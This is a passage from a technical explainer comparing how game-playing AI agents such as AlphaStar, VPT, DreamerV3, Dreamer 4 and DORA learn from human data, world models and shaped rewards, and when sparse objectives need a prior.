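SCC trained on one map, in games between Terran players. Each agent gained the equivalent of 30 years of experience, compared with 200 for AlphaStar's agents. In June 2020, SCC won 2–0 against each of two professional players, TIME and TooDming.

AlphaStar's builders found that starting agents from parameters trained on human games did not solve every exploration problem. An early attack with fast infantry called reapers is common among people and hard to stop, but exploiters rewarded only for winning struggled to learn it well. The team therefore started new exploiters from the current main agent and rewarded them for following a z (a summary of a human strategy) that included this attack. The exploiters became much stronger, and the main agent learned to defend against them.

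*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a Tencent agent that played Zerg and learned from 309,571 human replays. The team first copied AlphaStar's method closely, but their system generated practice data at only 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days. Human data evidently doesn't guarantee varied strategies when an agent has much less practice.

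Han and colleagues responded by giving the agent more human knowledge. They trained six extra imitation networks, each on replays with a particular unit or strategy, and used them as starting points for exploiters. They also wrote rules for a few key situations, such as a rule to prepare anti-aircraft defences after seeing enemy aircraft, and used a penalty similar to AlphaStar's to encourage the agent to follow them.

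The original KL penalty had also begun to slow the main agent's improvement, because it kept the agent close to Han and colleagues' imitating agent. That imitating agent was quite weak and lost some games to players in the Platinum league, two levels below Master. The team therefore added another penalty, which kept the main agent close to its own version from about 12 hours earlier during the first four minutes of each game. This reference improved along with the agent, and progress sped up considerably.

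After 57 days of training, the agent had won all 24 of its games against two Master players and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters. The Masters were playing Zerg, which was not their usual race, so the games against the Grandmasters are better evidence of the agent's strength.

### Learning from recordings alone

With enough recordings, an agent may improve on imitation without playing any practice games. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1.4 million human games. Its best agent won 90% of games against the earlier AlphaStar agent trained to imitate humans.

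Several standard methods for offline reinforcement learning, which trains agents only on recorded games, did worse than behavioural cloning. Some won no games against the weakest test opponent. A likely reason is that recordings cover only a tiny fraction of the possible actions. If a value function overestimates an action that people never took, the agent will start choosing it, and without practice games it can't discover the mistake.

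The successful methods were more cautious. They trained a policy to imitate people and a separate model to predict the winner of human games, then used the predictions to improve the policy. This resembles one round of AlphaStar's training, which kept updating the value function as the agent's play changed. The team also gave the network each player's rating as an input, so that they could set the rating to the maximum when the agent played.

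### StarCraft II without replays

Liu and colleagues also tried their small copy of AlphaStar without imitation. It received hardly any reward, because it picked actions at random and the game didn't allow most of them. This happened even though its interface was easier than that of DeepMind's 2017 agents, which had to select a unit on the screen before giving it an order. AlphaStar and its copy could give the order directly.

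The same researchers had more success with another agent, which started with random parameters and trained only on wins and losses. On a small map, it won 94% to 97% of its games against the three levels of built-in bots that cheat. But it chose from short sequences of actions that the team had extracted from expert replays, rather than from individual actions. It didn't have to imitate whole games, but it still got essential information from people, as the 2018 Tencent agent did from its hand-written commands.

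In *Compiled Agency*, by contrast, Huang and Xiao (2026) asked AI coding agents to write a program that plays StarCraft II, without giving them any replays or example code. The agents could run games, study the results and revise the program as often as they liked. The finished program then played 16 test games on unfamiliar maps, with no further help from the AI.

Three programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 44 of 48 games against the Elite bot. Three others won 33 of 48 against the strongest cheating bot, though one won only 5 of its 16. Depending on the map and the enemy's race, SCC won 8% to 38% of its games against that bot after imitation alone, and at least 96% after reinforcement learning.

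Coding agents can learn much more from a game than its result. One noticed that its program had won with only 2% of the allowed time left. It replayed the game with extra logging and found that the army was wandering because the program had no record of where the enemy's buildings were. It added a systematic search of the map, and the program won the same scenario in a third of the time. A policy gradient update would have made every action in the original game more likely, because the program won.

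This success doesn't show that an agent can learn StarCraft II without human knowledge, because language models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which probably includes advice about the game, and can already program. Huang and Xiao tested the programs only against built-in bots, so it's also unclear how well the programs would do against strong human players.

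## Minecraft diamonds: video pretraining and world models

Self-play gives a beginner an opponent it can beat, but Minecraft has no opponent to match the agent's level. A tree takes as many hits from a beginner as from an expert, and diamonds lie just as deep. An agent with almost no chance of success will stay that way until its designers change its controls, rewards or starting policy. VPT, DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 used different combinations of these changes.

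The path to a diamond has 12 items:

| Item | How the player gets it |
|---|---|
| Log | Hit a tree for about three seconds |
| Planks | Craft four from each log |
| Stick | Craft from planks |
| Crafting table | Craft from planks |
| Wooden pickaxe | Craft from planks and sticks at a crafting table |
| Cobblestone | Mine stone with a wooden pickaxe |
| Stone pickaxe | Craft from cobblestone and sticks at a crafting table |
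| Iron ore | Mine with a stone pickaxe |
| Furnace | Craft from eight pieces of cobblestone at a crafting table |
| Iron ingot | Smelt iron ore in a furnace |
| Iron pickaxe | Craft from three ingots and two sticks at a crafting table |
| Diamond | Mine deep underground with an iron pickaxe |

A diamond pickaxe, which was VPT's goal, takes three diamonds and two more sticks.

An agent that completed each of the 12 steps half the time would find a diamond in one episode out of 4,096. If the diamond were the only reward, the agent would learn nothing from the other episodes. All three teams therefore rewarded their agents for earlier steps as well.

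### How VPT learned from online videos

Online videos don't show which keys players pressed or how they moved the mouse, so Baker and colleagues first paid people to play while software recorded these actions. They used 1,962 hours of the recordings to train an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that infers the actions from footage.

This is much easier than playing the game, because the network can use frames from both before and after the action. If the inventory screen opens in the next frame, the player must have pressed the E key. A policy has to predict the key press before the screen opens, so it has to work out what the player intends to do. For a clip of T frames, the inverse dynamics model estimates p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T), while the policy estimates π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ).

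The model processes 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, at a time. On recordings it had not trained on, it identified 90.6% of key presses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movements. When labelling videos, the researchers kept its predictions only for the middle 64 frames of each clip, where it had plenty of footage before and after each frame.

The researchers found about 270,000 hours of video by searching for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners". A small classifier then removed segments that showed a logo or the player's face, or that came from other game modes. The inverse dynamics model labelled the remaining 70,000 hours, and a network with half a billion parameters learned to predict these labels from earlier frames alone.

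Early versions of this clone often stood still. People press nothing on about 35% of frames, but the clone sometimes pressed nothing on 95% or more. The team solved this by training only on frames that contained an action.

After training, the clone could chop down trees, swim, hunt animals and climb by placing blocks under its feet. But it made an average of only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the paid players made 5.44, and it never progressed beyond making them.

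The team then continued cloning on a narrower set of videos, with descriptions such as "new world" or "let's play episode 1". This clone made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the original but showed no new skills. They also tried 420 hours of recordings in which paid players built a house within ten minutes. That clone made 213 times as many crafting tables as the original, and even some stone tools.

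Surprisingly, the early-game clone was a better starting point for reinforcement learning than the house-building clone. In preliminary tests, the house-building clone improved faster at first, but after 800,000 episodes the early-game clone overtook it and began to show signs of smelting iron. The researchers therefore used the early-game clone in their main experiment.

### VPT's rewards

Baker and colleagues set the rewards by working backwards from the diamond pickaxe and estimating how many of each item a player would need. The agent earned a reward for each item up to that number.

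| Items and the number rewarded | Reward for the full number |
|---|---|
| 8 logs, 20 planks, 16 sticks, 1 crafting table, 1 wooden pickaxe, 11 cobblestone, 1 stone pickaxe, 1 furnace | 1 for each kind of item |
| 5 coal, 16 torches | 2 for each kind |
| 3 iron ore, 3 iron ingots, 1 iron pickaxe | 4 for each kind |
| Diamonds, without limit | 8 for every three |
| Diamond pickaxes, without limit | 8 for each one |

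One plank therefore earns a reward of only 1/20, so collecting wood can't distract the agent for long. The team included coal and torches because people find them useful, but the agent rarely placed torches or burned coal.

Even with these rewards, the agent could go thousands of actions without receiving one. The discount factor was 0.999 per frame, so the reward for a diamond four minutes away was discounted to less than 1% of its value. The agent's incentive to make an iron pickaxe therefore came almost entirely from the pickaxe's own reward of 4, rather than from the diamonds it could then mine.

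The rewards could also mislead the agent. Once it has a wooden pickaxe, the quickest way to earn more reward is to dig straight down for cobblestone. But this leaves the crafting table on the surface, and the agent needs a table to make a stone pickaxe. It would do better to take a few seconds to pick up the table first, though that earns no immediate reward.

### Removing VPT's ingredients

Reinforcement learning took about six days on 80 GPUs, while more than 56,000 CPU cores ran the game. The team used a smaller clone with 248 million parameters to save computation. A KL penalty kept the agent close to the cloned policy, as it did for AlphaStar.

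The KL penalty also replaced the reward that designers often give an agent for varying its actions, which is meant to encourage exploration. In Minecraft, random key presses almost never achieve anything. With the penalty, an agent that has no reason to prefer one action over another imitates people instead of acting randomly. The penalty's weight started at 0.2 and shrank after every update, to about 0.03 by the end. This protected the clone's skills early in training and let the agent depart from human play later.

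The researchers trained four versions of the agent:

| Starting policy | KL penalty | How far the agent got |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | No | Occasional sticks, but never a reliable supply of logs |
| Clone of all the videos | Yes | Iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
| Early-game clone | No | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |
| Early-game clone | Yes | Diamonds in almost 20% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

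The version without a penalty never learned to make anything beyond the four items that the early-game clone could already make, and stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes. Baker and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. The clone had seen people smelt iron, so it probably had some tendency to use a furnace in the right situation. But the agent could not earn reward from this tendency until it had ore and a furnace, and until then, training on logs and planks kept changing the same network and could erase what it had learned about smelting.

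The early-game run without a penalty also used a lower learning rate than the run with one, which probably made the comparison fairer. At the standard learning rate, the agent without a penalty didn't even learn to collect logs, so the team tried five rates and reported the best.

Each version was trained only once, but luck is unlikely to explain differences this large. An agent starting from random parameters needed human data to make progress with these controls and this much practice. We can't tell from this result whether it would also have needed human data with easier controls.

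The complete agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of its ten-minute episodes. Human players who were trying to make a diamond pickaxe made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, found a diamond in 15% and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%. The agent was at least as good as these players at finding diamonds, but much worse at making a pickaxe from them. In episodes where they found diamonds, the players made the pickaxe about four times out of five, and the agent about one time out of eight.

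### How DreamerV3 learns a world model

DreamerV3 learned its world model from its own play. Practising inside the model let it learn much more from each hour in the real game.

The world model has a memory, h, that summarises what has happened so far. At each step, an *encoder* combines h with the new image and other observations and compresses them into a short code, z. A second network, the *dynamics predictor*, predicts z from h alone. If this prediction is good, the model can continue without real images. It predicts a code, updates its memory with that code and the next action, and then predicts another code. Three more networks use h and z to reconstruct the image, predict the reward and predict whether the episode will continue.

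The networks train together on stretches of recorded play, 64 steps long. In the version of the paper published in *Nature*, Hafner and colleagues give the loss as

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

L_pred measures errors in reconstructing the image and in predicting the reward and whether the episode continues. L_dyn is the KL divergence between the encoder's code and the dynamics predictor's prediction of it, and it trains the predictor. L_rep is the same divergence, but it trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict.

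The last term, L_rep, could push the encoder to give every image the same code, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. To prevent this, the team gave L_rep a small weight and made both divergences stop affecting training once they fall below a fixed threshold. Training then concentrates on the prediction errors.

An agent in Minecraft can go for minutes without a reward, but it receives a new image 20 times a second. The world model can learn from these images how trees, tools and tunnels behave, even in an episode that earns almost no reward. To test how much this mattered, the researchers stopped different learning signals from shaping the model's codes. Across 14 varied tasks, performance depended mostly on reconstructing observations and much less on predicting rewards and values.

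### Practising inside the model

DreamerV3 practises by taking a moment from its recorded play and having the world model continue from there. The policy, which the paper calls the actor, chooses actions, and the world model predicts what happens next. Each imagined sequence lasts about 15 steps, or three-quarters of a second, which is far too short to make a pickaxe or find a diamond.

The value function, or critic, makes up for this by estimating the rewards that would come after the sequence ends. For each imagined step, the algorithm computes a return that mixes predicted rewards with these estimates:

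Rₜ = rₜ + γ × [(1 − λ) × vₜ₊₁ + λ × Rₜ₊₁]

Here rₜ is the predicted reward, vₜ₊₁ is the critic's estimate for the next situation, and λ = 0.95 sets the balance between the two. At the last step, the return equals the critic's estimate. If the model predicts that the episode has ended, the return excludes later rewards.

We can try this in the four-square corridor, where γ is 0.9 and the diamond is on square 3. Suppose the agent has only moved at random, and its critic values squares 0, 1 and 2 at 0.43, 0.52 and 0.74. The agent imagines taking two steps right from square 0 to square 2. The return on square 2 is the critic's estimate, 0.74, and discounting it gives about 0.67 on square 1 and about 0.6 on square 0. Since 0.6 is well above the old estimate of 0.43, the update makes a step to the right more likely. The critic's estimate for square 2 lets the agent learn from this sequence even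 though it stops before the diamond.

The critic learns to predict these returns, so its estimates spread backwards from rewards to earlier situations. In Minecraft, it might first learn that having three ingots and two sticks next to a crafting table is valuable, because a reward usually follows within seconds. Imagined sequences that end in this situation then raise its estimate for the moments just before it, such as collecting the last ingot from the furnace. A reward 333 steps away is about 22 imagined sequences away, so it can affect the critic's estimate for the present only in stages.

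Discounting still reduces the value of later rewards, so a diamond one minute in the future counts for only about 3% of its full value. Like VPT, DreamerV3 therefore depended heavily on rewards for earlier items.

The agent can also learn many times from a rare success, such as a first iron pickaxe made by luck. It stored up to five million steps of play and trained on each one about 32 times on average. If every replayed step starts an imagined sequence, the agent practises roughly 480 imagined steps for each real one.

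But none of this helps until the agent has had some success in the real game. DreamerV3 encourages exploration with a small bonus for keeping action probabilities spread out. It scales down large returns so that they don't swamp this bonus, but leaves small returns unchanged. Many other algorithms scale their advantages to a standard size. When rewards are rare, this can magnify random noise until it outweighs the bonus, and the agent stops exploring too early.

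### What DreamerV3 was rewarded for

DreamerV3 found diamonds "from scratch" in the sense that it used no human recordings, but it was rewarded for more than finding the diamond. It received +1 the first time it obtained each of the 12 items in an episode, so the diamond earned the same reward as the first log. It also gained 0.01 for each heart of health it recovered and lost 0.01 for each one it lost. The team did not test whether these health rewards helped.

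The agent earned a reward only for the first copy of each item, so it couldn't build up reward by repeating an easy step. But it had to learn to mine at least eleven pieces of cobblestone for a stone pickaxe and a furnace, with no reward after the first piece. An agent that maximised this reward perfectly would usually try to reach a diamond, because that is the only way to earn the twelfth point.

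Hafner and colleagues also made the game easier to control in several ways:

- Blocks broke faster than normal, so the agent didn't have to hold down a button for many steps in a row.
- A single command crafted an item, so the agent didn't have to open a menu and drag materials into place.
- The jump key stayed down for 200 milliseconds after each press, because a shorter press often did nothing.
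- The agent received the exact number of each item in its inventory, its health, hunger and breath, and a list of the largest number of each item that it had held during the episode. The list showed which rewards it had already collected.

These changes made the agent much more likely to do something useful by chance, without telling it what to do. The team also fixed a fault in the original research environment, which had ended the episode as soon as the agent broke diamond ore, often before it could pick up the diamond.

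### DreamerV3's results

In the first version of the paper, from January 2023, Hafner and colleagues trained 40 agents for 100 million steps each, and 24 of them found at least one diamond. The first diamond came after 29 million steps. The most successful agent found diamonds in only six episodes. All ten agents trained with a revised version of the algorithm found diamonds, and by the end of training they did so in 0.4% of episodes.

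Scientific American (2025) quotes Hafner as saying that DreamerV3 takes about nine days of continuous play to find a diamond. This is probably how long the computers ran, since each full training run took about that long. But 64 copies of the game ran in parallel, and 100 million steps equal about 58 days of play at normal speed.

The team trained three older algorithms in the same environment for the same number of steps:

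| Algorithm | Average reward per episode, out of about 12 | Ever found a diamond? |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 9.1 | Yes, in all ten runs |
| IMPALA | 7.1 | No |
| Rainbow | 6.3 | No |
| PPO | 5.1 | No |

None of these older algorithms learns a world model, so the comparison suggests having one helped DreamerV3. But DreamerV3 also differs from them in many other ways, including how it explores and how often it reuses old experience. The researchers didn't isolate the effect of practising in imagination on finding diamonds.

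Even PPO collected about five of the 12 items per episode, and several of the older algorithms sometimes reached the iron pickaxe. VPT's randomly initialised agent made much less progress despite about 140 times as much practice, probably mainly because DreamerV3's environment had easier controls. Neither team tested this by training the same algorithm with both sets of controls.

### Dreamer 4: a model of the game from recordings

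In real-world tasks such as robotics, letting a half-trained agent practise can be slow or dangerous. Hafner and colleagues therefore gave Dreamer 4 a harder version of the diamond problem, in which it had to play with a mouse and keyboard and could not practise in the real game. It learned only from 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI had paid for and recorded during the VPT project.

Dreamer 4 needs a much more accurate world model than DreamerV3, which can correct a false prediction the next time it plays the real game. Dreamer 4 doesn't play the real game until its final test. Its world model has two billion parameters. One part compresses each video frame, and another predicts the next compressed frame from earlier frames and the player's actions.

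During training, the second part learns to remove noise from partly scrambled frames. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in steps. This usually takes dozens of steps, which would be too slow for practice. The team trained the network to take larger steps, so that four were enough. The model then produced 21 frames per second on a single graphics processor, slightly faster than Minecraft runs.

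To check the accuracy of Dreamer 4's world model, a person tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall, riding a boat and using a furnace, and completed 14. In the large version of Oasis, an earlier model of Minecraft, the player completed only five, partly because Oasis would fill in whole structures after the player had placed a few blocks. But Dreamer 4's model could use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the inventory sometimes became unclear or changed into something else.

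Most of the model's knowledge came from the video rather than the recorded actions. The researchers trained versions that saw all the video but only some of the key presses and mouse movements. On one measure of image quality, a version given the actions for only 100 hours of video achieved 85% of the accuracy gained from having all the actions, and on another it achieved 100%. A future version might therefore learn mostly from ordinary web videos, as VPT did, but without needing them to be labelled first.

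### Training Dreamer 4's policy

After training the world model, the team added a policy and a reward predictor. They divided the path to a diamond into 20 tasks, such as mining a log, opening a furnace or using a stone pickaxe. The recordings included a log of game events, which showed when a player had completed each task. The policy learned to imitate players who were about to complete a given task, and the reward predictor learned to recognise when the task was complete.

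Reinforcement learning then trained the policy inside the world model, using predicted success at the current task as the reward. Every imagined sequence began from a moment in the human recordings, which removed much of the exploration problem. The agent could practise mining diamonds without first making an iron pickaxe, because it could start from a moment when a human player already had one.

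The update rule also gives rare successes more weight. It averages separately over the actions that turned out better than expected and those that turned out worse, and counts the two averages equally. If 10 actions out of 100 turned out better than expected, each of them gets nine times as much weight as each of the other 90.

A KL penalty kept the policy close to the one trained to imitate humans. This preserved human skills and should also help keep the agent in situations that the world model can predict. Without such a limit, an agent could learn to exploit the model's mistakes in ways that would earn no reward in the real game, for example by taking an action that the model wrongly predicts will turn an inventory item into a better one.

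Dreamer 4 learned how to do each task, but people chose the order of the tasks. During the final test, the agent followed a fixed list of 25 instructions, which began with mining logs and crafting planks and ended with mining diamonds for the rest of the episode. The instructions included crafting and placing a new crafting table for each pickaxe, so the agent never had to find its way back to an old one.

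### Removing Dreamer 4's ingredients

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes. These are the percentages of episodes in which the agents obtained four of the items:

| Agent | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT's early-game clone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloning without instructions | 33.8 | 8.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloning with instructions | 86.5 | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
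| Cloning from Gemma 3, with instructions | 94.1 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0 |
| World model and cloning, without instructions | 77.3 | 38.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| World model and cloning, with instructions | 97.3 | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0 |
| Complete Dreamer 4 | 96.6 | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Cloning was much more successful when it started from Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on a huge amount of text and images, but starting from the Minecraft world model worked even better. Learning to predict video of the game evidently also helped the network choose actions.

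When the team removed the instructions from the agent that combined the world model with cloning, the share of episodes in which it obtained an iron pickaxe fell from 16.9% to 0.1%. Without instructions, a cloned agent has to infer what to do next, and the people in the recordings were often doing something other than looking for diamonds. The researchers did not report a version with reinforcement learning but no instructions.

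Reinforcement learning had little effect on the easy items, which the agent could already make almost every time. It helped much more towards the end of the chain, raising the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29%. It also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe in successful episodes from 17 minutes to 13.3.

Only the complete agent found any diamonds, in seven of its 1,000 episodes. A gap of seven to zero is unlikely to be luck, but with so few successes, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.4%. The last step was the hardest. Dreamer 4 found a diamond in only about one in 40 of the episodes in which it made an iron pickaxe, compared with about one in four for the complete VPT agent.

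Dreamer 4's results also complicate VPT's conclusion that recordings of paid players were far more useful for labelling web videos than for direct cloning. In VPT's tests, clones didn't begin to make crafting tables until they had more than 5,000 hours of training data. But the Dreamer team trained a clone directly on the relevant parts of 2,541 hours of recordings, and even without instructions it made a crafting table in 64% of episodes, compared with 5% for VPT's early-game clone. The newer clone had sharper images, a different training method and more carefully selected data, so we can't tell which of these made the difference.

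### Comparing the three agents

| | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 128 × 128 image | 64 × 64 image, inventory, health, hunger and breath | 640 × 360 image |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Crafting commands and faster block breaking | Mouse and keyboard |
| Human recordings | 1,962 hours with actions, about 70,000 hours of web video | None | 2,541 hours with actions |
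| Practice in the real game | About 194,000 hours | About 1,400 hours | None |
| Training reward | 15 kinds of item, up to a set number of most | First of each of 12 items, plus small rewards for health | Predicted success at 20 tasks |
| Instructions during play | None | None | A fixed list of 25 |
| Length of an episode | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
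| Average play per successful episode | About 50 minutes | Up to 125 hours | About 140 hours |

VPT is by far the most successful of the three, even after allowing for the different episode lengths. But it also had vastly more data and practice, so its lead doesn't show that learning from videos is better than learning a world model. Nobody has reported how DreamerV3 would do after 194,000 hours in the game, or how VPT would do after 1,400.

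Comparing the two systems by computation, however, is unfair to VPT, because it spent much of its computation learning to use a mouse and keyboard, which DreamerV3 never had to do. The first version of the DreamerV3 paper also gives VPT's success rate for diamonds as 2.5%, but that is its rate for diamond pickaxes.

The Dreamer 4 paper states that its agent substantially outperformed VPT with 100 times less data. This is true only of VPT's cloned policy, which was trained without reinforcement learning and given no instructions to follow. The complete VPT agent finds diamonds almost 30 times as often as Dreamer 4, in a sixth of the time. The figure of 100 also counts all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI collected, but VPT trained on only about 70,000 of them, or 28 times as many as Dreamer 4.

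DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 have similar success rates but solved different problems. DreamerV3 had to discover every step by itself, while Dreamer 4 had to carry out steps it had seen in recordings without ever having played the game.

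## When a sparse objective needs a prior

AlphaZero learned chess from wins and losses alone. VPT's agent, when it started from random parameters, never learned to collect logs reliably, even with a reward for every item. A four-step argument might explain why some agents need a prior and others don't:

1. An agent can learn from reward only if its results vary.
2. Random play gives varied results only if a beginner sometimes succeeds by luck, or if it plays an opponent as weak as itself.
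3. Where neither is true, the agent needs intermediate rewards, human data or a prior from other training.
4. Which objectives an agent can learn therefore depends on the environment and the prior, as well as on the reward.

The conclusion fits the evidence well, but each of the steps leading to it needs some correction.

### Results have to vary for the right reasons

Language models give the cleanest example of learning that stops when results don't vary. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, computes the advantage of solution i as

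Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If one solution out of eight is right, its advantage is about 2.65, and each wrong solution gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the exploration inefficiency problem, and *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) notes that it makes training stagnate.

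To learn to win, an agent needs some wins as well as losses, and its actions have to affect which it gets. A reward decided by a coin toss would vary as much as possible but teach the agent nothing, because its actions wouldn't change the result. DeepMind's 2017 StarCraft II agents learned to turn losses into ties by moving their buildings out of reach, but they didn't learn to win.

Agents can also learn a lot without any reward. DreamerV3's world model learned from images, and behavioural cloning learns from recordings. Agents still have to learn which outcomes earn reward, but either kind of learning can make a first success more likely or more useful.

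### Two self-play agents with opposite results

If a weak opponent were all a beginner needed, self-play should work in any two-sided game. Berner and colleagues and Vinyals and colleagues each ran a small test of this, and the results seem to contradict each other. OpenAI Five, rewarded only for the result of the match, learned to beat a scripted bot easily. AlphaStar, trained without human data, ended up weaker than the easiest built-in bot. The tests differed in many ways, though:

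| | OpenAI Five, result only | AlphaStar, no human data |
|---|---|---|
| Possible choices per step | 8,000 to 80,000 | About 10²⁶ |
| What a beginner starts with | A hero that can fight, and creeps that attack by themselves | A small base and a few workers |
| What winning requires | Destroying the enemy's main building | Destroying every enemy building |
| Hand-written help | Rules for buying items, improving abilities and running the courier | No comparable rules |
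| How the designers chose the network | While training with shaped rewards | By how well it learned from human replays |
| Opponents in the test | Included a scripted bot | Included agents that specialised in human strategies |

The most important difference may be how often two beginners draw. Creeps usually end a Dota 2 match, while two StarCraft II players who can't build an army may be unable to defeat each other. Frequent draws probably stopped the Capture the Flag agent that was rewarded only for results, and they could have stopped AlphaStar too. This explanation is partly a guess, because Vinyals and colleagues did not report how often their beginners drew.

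An experiment with the board game Diplomacy casts doubt on another seemingly obvious explanation, the number of choices. Players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and reveal their orders at the same time. A player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 cities and regions called supply centres. A player with 17 units has about 26 valid orders for each, so a turn often allows more than 10²⁰ combinations. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria, with no human data and no reward shaping.

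DORA explores by editing promising actions that one of its networks proposes. It takes one of these actions, picks a place on the map, and gives random new orders to the player's units next to that place. It does this many times and keeps the best edited action if it improves on the existing ones. In one position, only two actions let Austria drive out a French unit, and random sampling would find one of them about once in a million tries. When Bakhtin and colleagues added random actions to the network's proposals during training, DORA's Elo rating rose from 927 to 956. Adding edited actions instead raised it to 1,023.

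DORA scored 78%, after a correction for luck, in 26 games against top players of this version. The players could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. However, a program trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 86% of its games against it.

Designers therefore don't always need human data when the number of possible actions is huge. But DORA had two advantages over AlphaStar. It had the exact rules, so it could look one turn ahead, and even a draw could provide a useful training signal, because the score depends on how many supply centres each player holds. In a draw, a player with ten centres against an opponent with five gets 10² / (10² + 5²), or 80%.

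DORA's rating also rose by 225 points when the team changed its network design, more than twice the gain from edited actions. Part of AlphaStar's failure without replays could therefore come from a network badly suited to learning from scratch, rather than from the missing human knowledge.

### Other ways to get a first success

Minecraft has no opponent, and a beginner almost never finds a diamond. Suppose that an agent has a one in ten chance of completing each of the 12 steps to a diamond once it has done the earlier ones. If only the diamond earns a reward, the agent needs 10¹² attempts on average to get its first reward. If every item along the way earns one, and the agent masters each step soon after its first success, it needs about ten attempts per step, or 120 in all. Real training is much less tidy, but milestones help so much because the agent has to be lucky only once at each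 step, rather than at all of them in the same episode.

DreamerV3 used no human recordings, but people who already knew which items lead to a diamond chose the milestones it was rewarded for. Hafner and colleagues did not test it with a reward for the diamond alone. It would probably have failed that test, since it rarely found diamonds even with the other 11 rewards.

A prior can also come from other training that uses no human data. *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated drones to play volleyball in teams of three. Each drone adjusts its rotors 50 times a second, and a rally lasts up to 15 seconds. Even when both teams are beginners, one of them wins the point, because a team that fails to return the ball loses it. But the result gives almost no information about any one of the hundreds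 of rotor adjustments.

The team therefore first used shaped rewards to train seven skills, such as serving and attacking. A separate network then learned by self-play to choose among these skills, with rewards for winning and for hitting the ball. The team then trained the skills and the strategy together on the same rewards, using a KL penalty to keep each skill close to a reference version. The finished agent won 71.5% of its games against the version from before this joint training, and about 86% on average against four agents trained by self-play without separate skills.

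Designers can also change the environment so that a beginner sometimes succeeds. DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single command. Dreamer 4 began its imagined practice from moments that human players had already reached, and Pang and colleagues first trained their StarCraft II agent against weaker opponents.

| Training run | Results that a beginner gets | Other help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
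| AlphaZero | Some wins and losses, even with random moves | Exact rules and search | Beat Stockfish |
| OpenAI Five, result only | Usually a winner | Hand-written rules for items | Beat a scripted bot |
| AlphaStar, no human data | Possibly many draws | Little | Weaker than the easiest bot |
| Capture the Flag, result only | Probably mostly 0–0 draws | Little | Learned nothing |
| DORA, two players | Scores that can vary even in draws | Exact rules, one-turn search and edited actions | Beat top players |
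| VPT, random parameters | Almost no reward | Rewards for items | Occasional sticks |
| DreamerV3 | Some early items by luck | Rewards for items and easier controls | Diamonds in all ten final runs |
| Drone volleyball | Points that say little about rotor control | Skills trained with shaped rewards | Beat agents without separate skills |

The reward alone doesn't predict these outcomes. OpenAI Five and the Capture the Flag agent were both rewarded only for results, and VPT and DreamerV3 were both rewarded for items.

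### Do exact rules count as a prior?

A prior is information about good play, while the rules of a game only determine what can happen. One way to tell them apart is to imagine reversing the objective. An agent trained to lose at chess would find the exact rules as useful as AlphaZero did, so the rules are part of the environment. OpenAI Five's hand-written purchasing rules count as a prior because people chose the items to help it win, and the same purchases would hinder an agent that was trying to lose.

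Other cases fall in between. DreamerV3's crafting commands would help an agent build a house as well as find a diamond, so they are mostly part of the environment. DORA's edits rely on the assumption that neighbouring units need matching orders, which is a weak prior about good play. Hand-written commands, such as those Sun and colleagues used for StarCraft II, contain much more knowledge about good play. In *AI and Wargaming*, Goodman, Risi and Lucas (2020) estimate that such scripts can speed up learning or planning by orders of magnitude, while reducing flexibility.

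Knowing the rules still gives a program a large advantage if it can run them quickly. Goodman and colleagues say that access to a fast simulator that can be copied is a key factor in how difficult a game is for AI, although it isn't strictly part of the game.

### Could more computation replace a prior?

Whether a sparse objective needs a prior depends on how rare success is. OpenAI's one-hero agent took about ten times as long to train when it was rewarded only for results, which is still feasible for a well-funded lab. AlphaStar's test without human data ran for about a twentieth as long as its full training run, so a longer test might have turned out differently.

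In Minecraft, an untrained agent that attacks at random would almost certainly not collect a single log in as much practice as VPT had. Each further action that it must get right, with a 50% chance of doing so, doubles the average amount of practice it would need.

A better policy helps far more than extra computation here, because an agent that usually keeps attacking soon gets its first log. The improvement can come from human videos, easier controls or a better method of exploration. More computation could therefore replace human data if it were used for smarter exploration, but not if it were used only for more random attempts.

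### Diplomacy with seven players

An agent can also get plenty of reward in self-play and still need human data. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another DORA agent from scratch for the "no-press" version of ordinary seven-player Diplomacy, in which players can't talk to each other. They tested agents by putting one in a game with six copies of another. If all seven played equally well, each would score about 14.3%.

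| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot, an earlier agent that used human data | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
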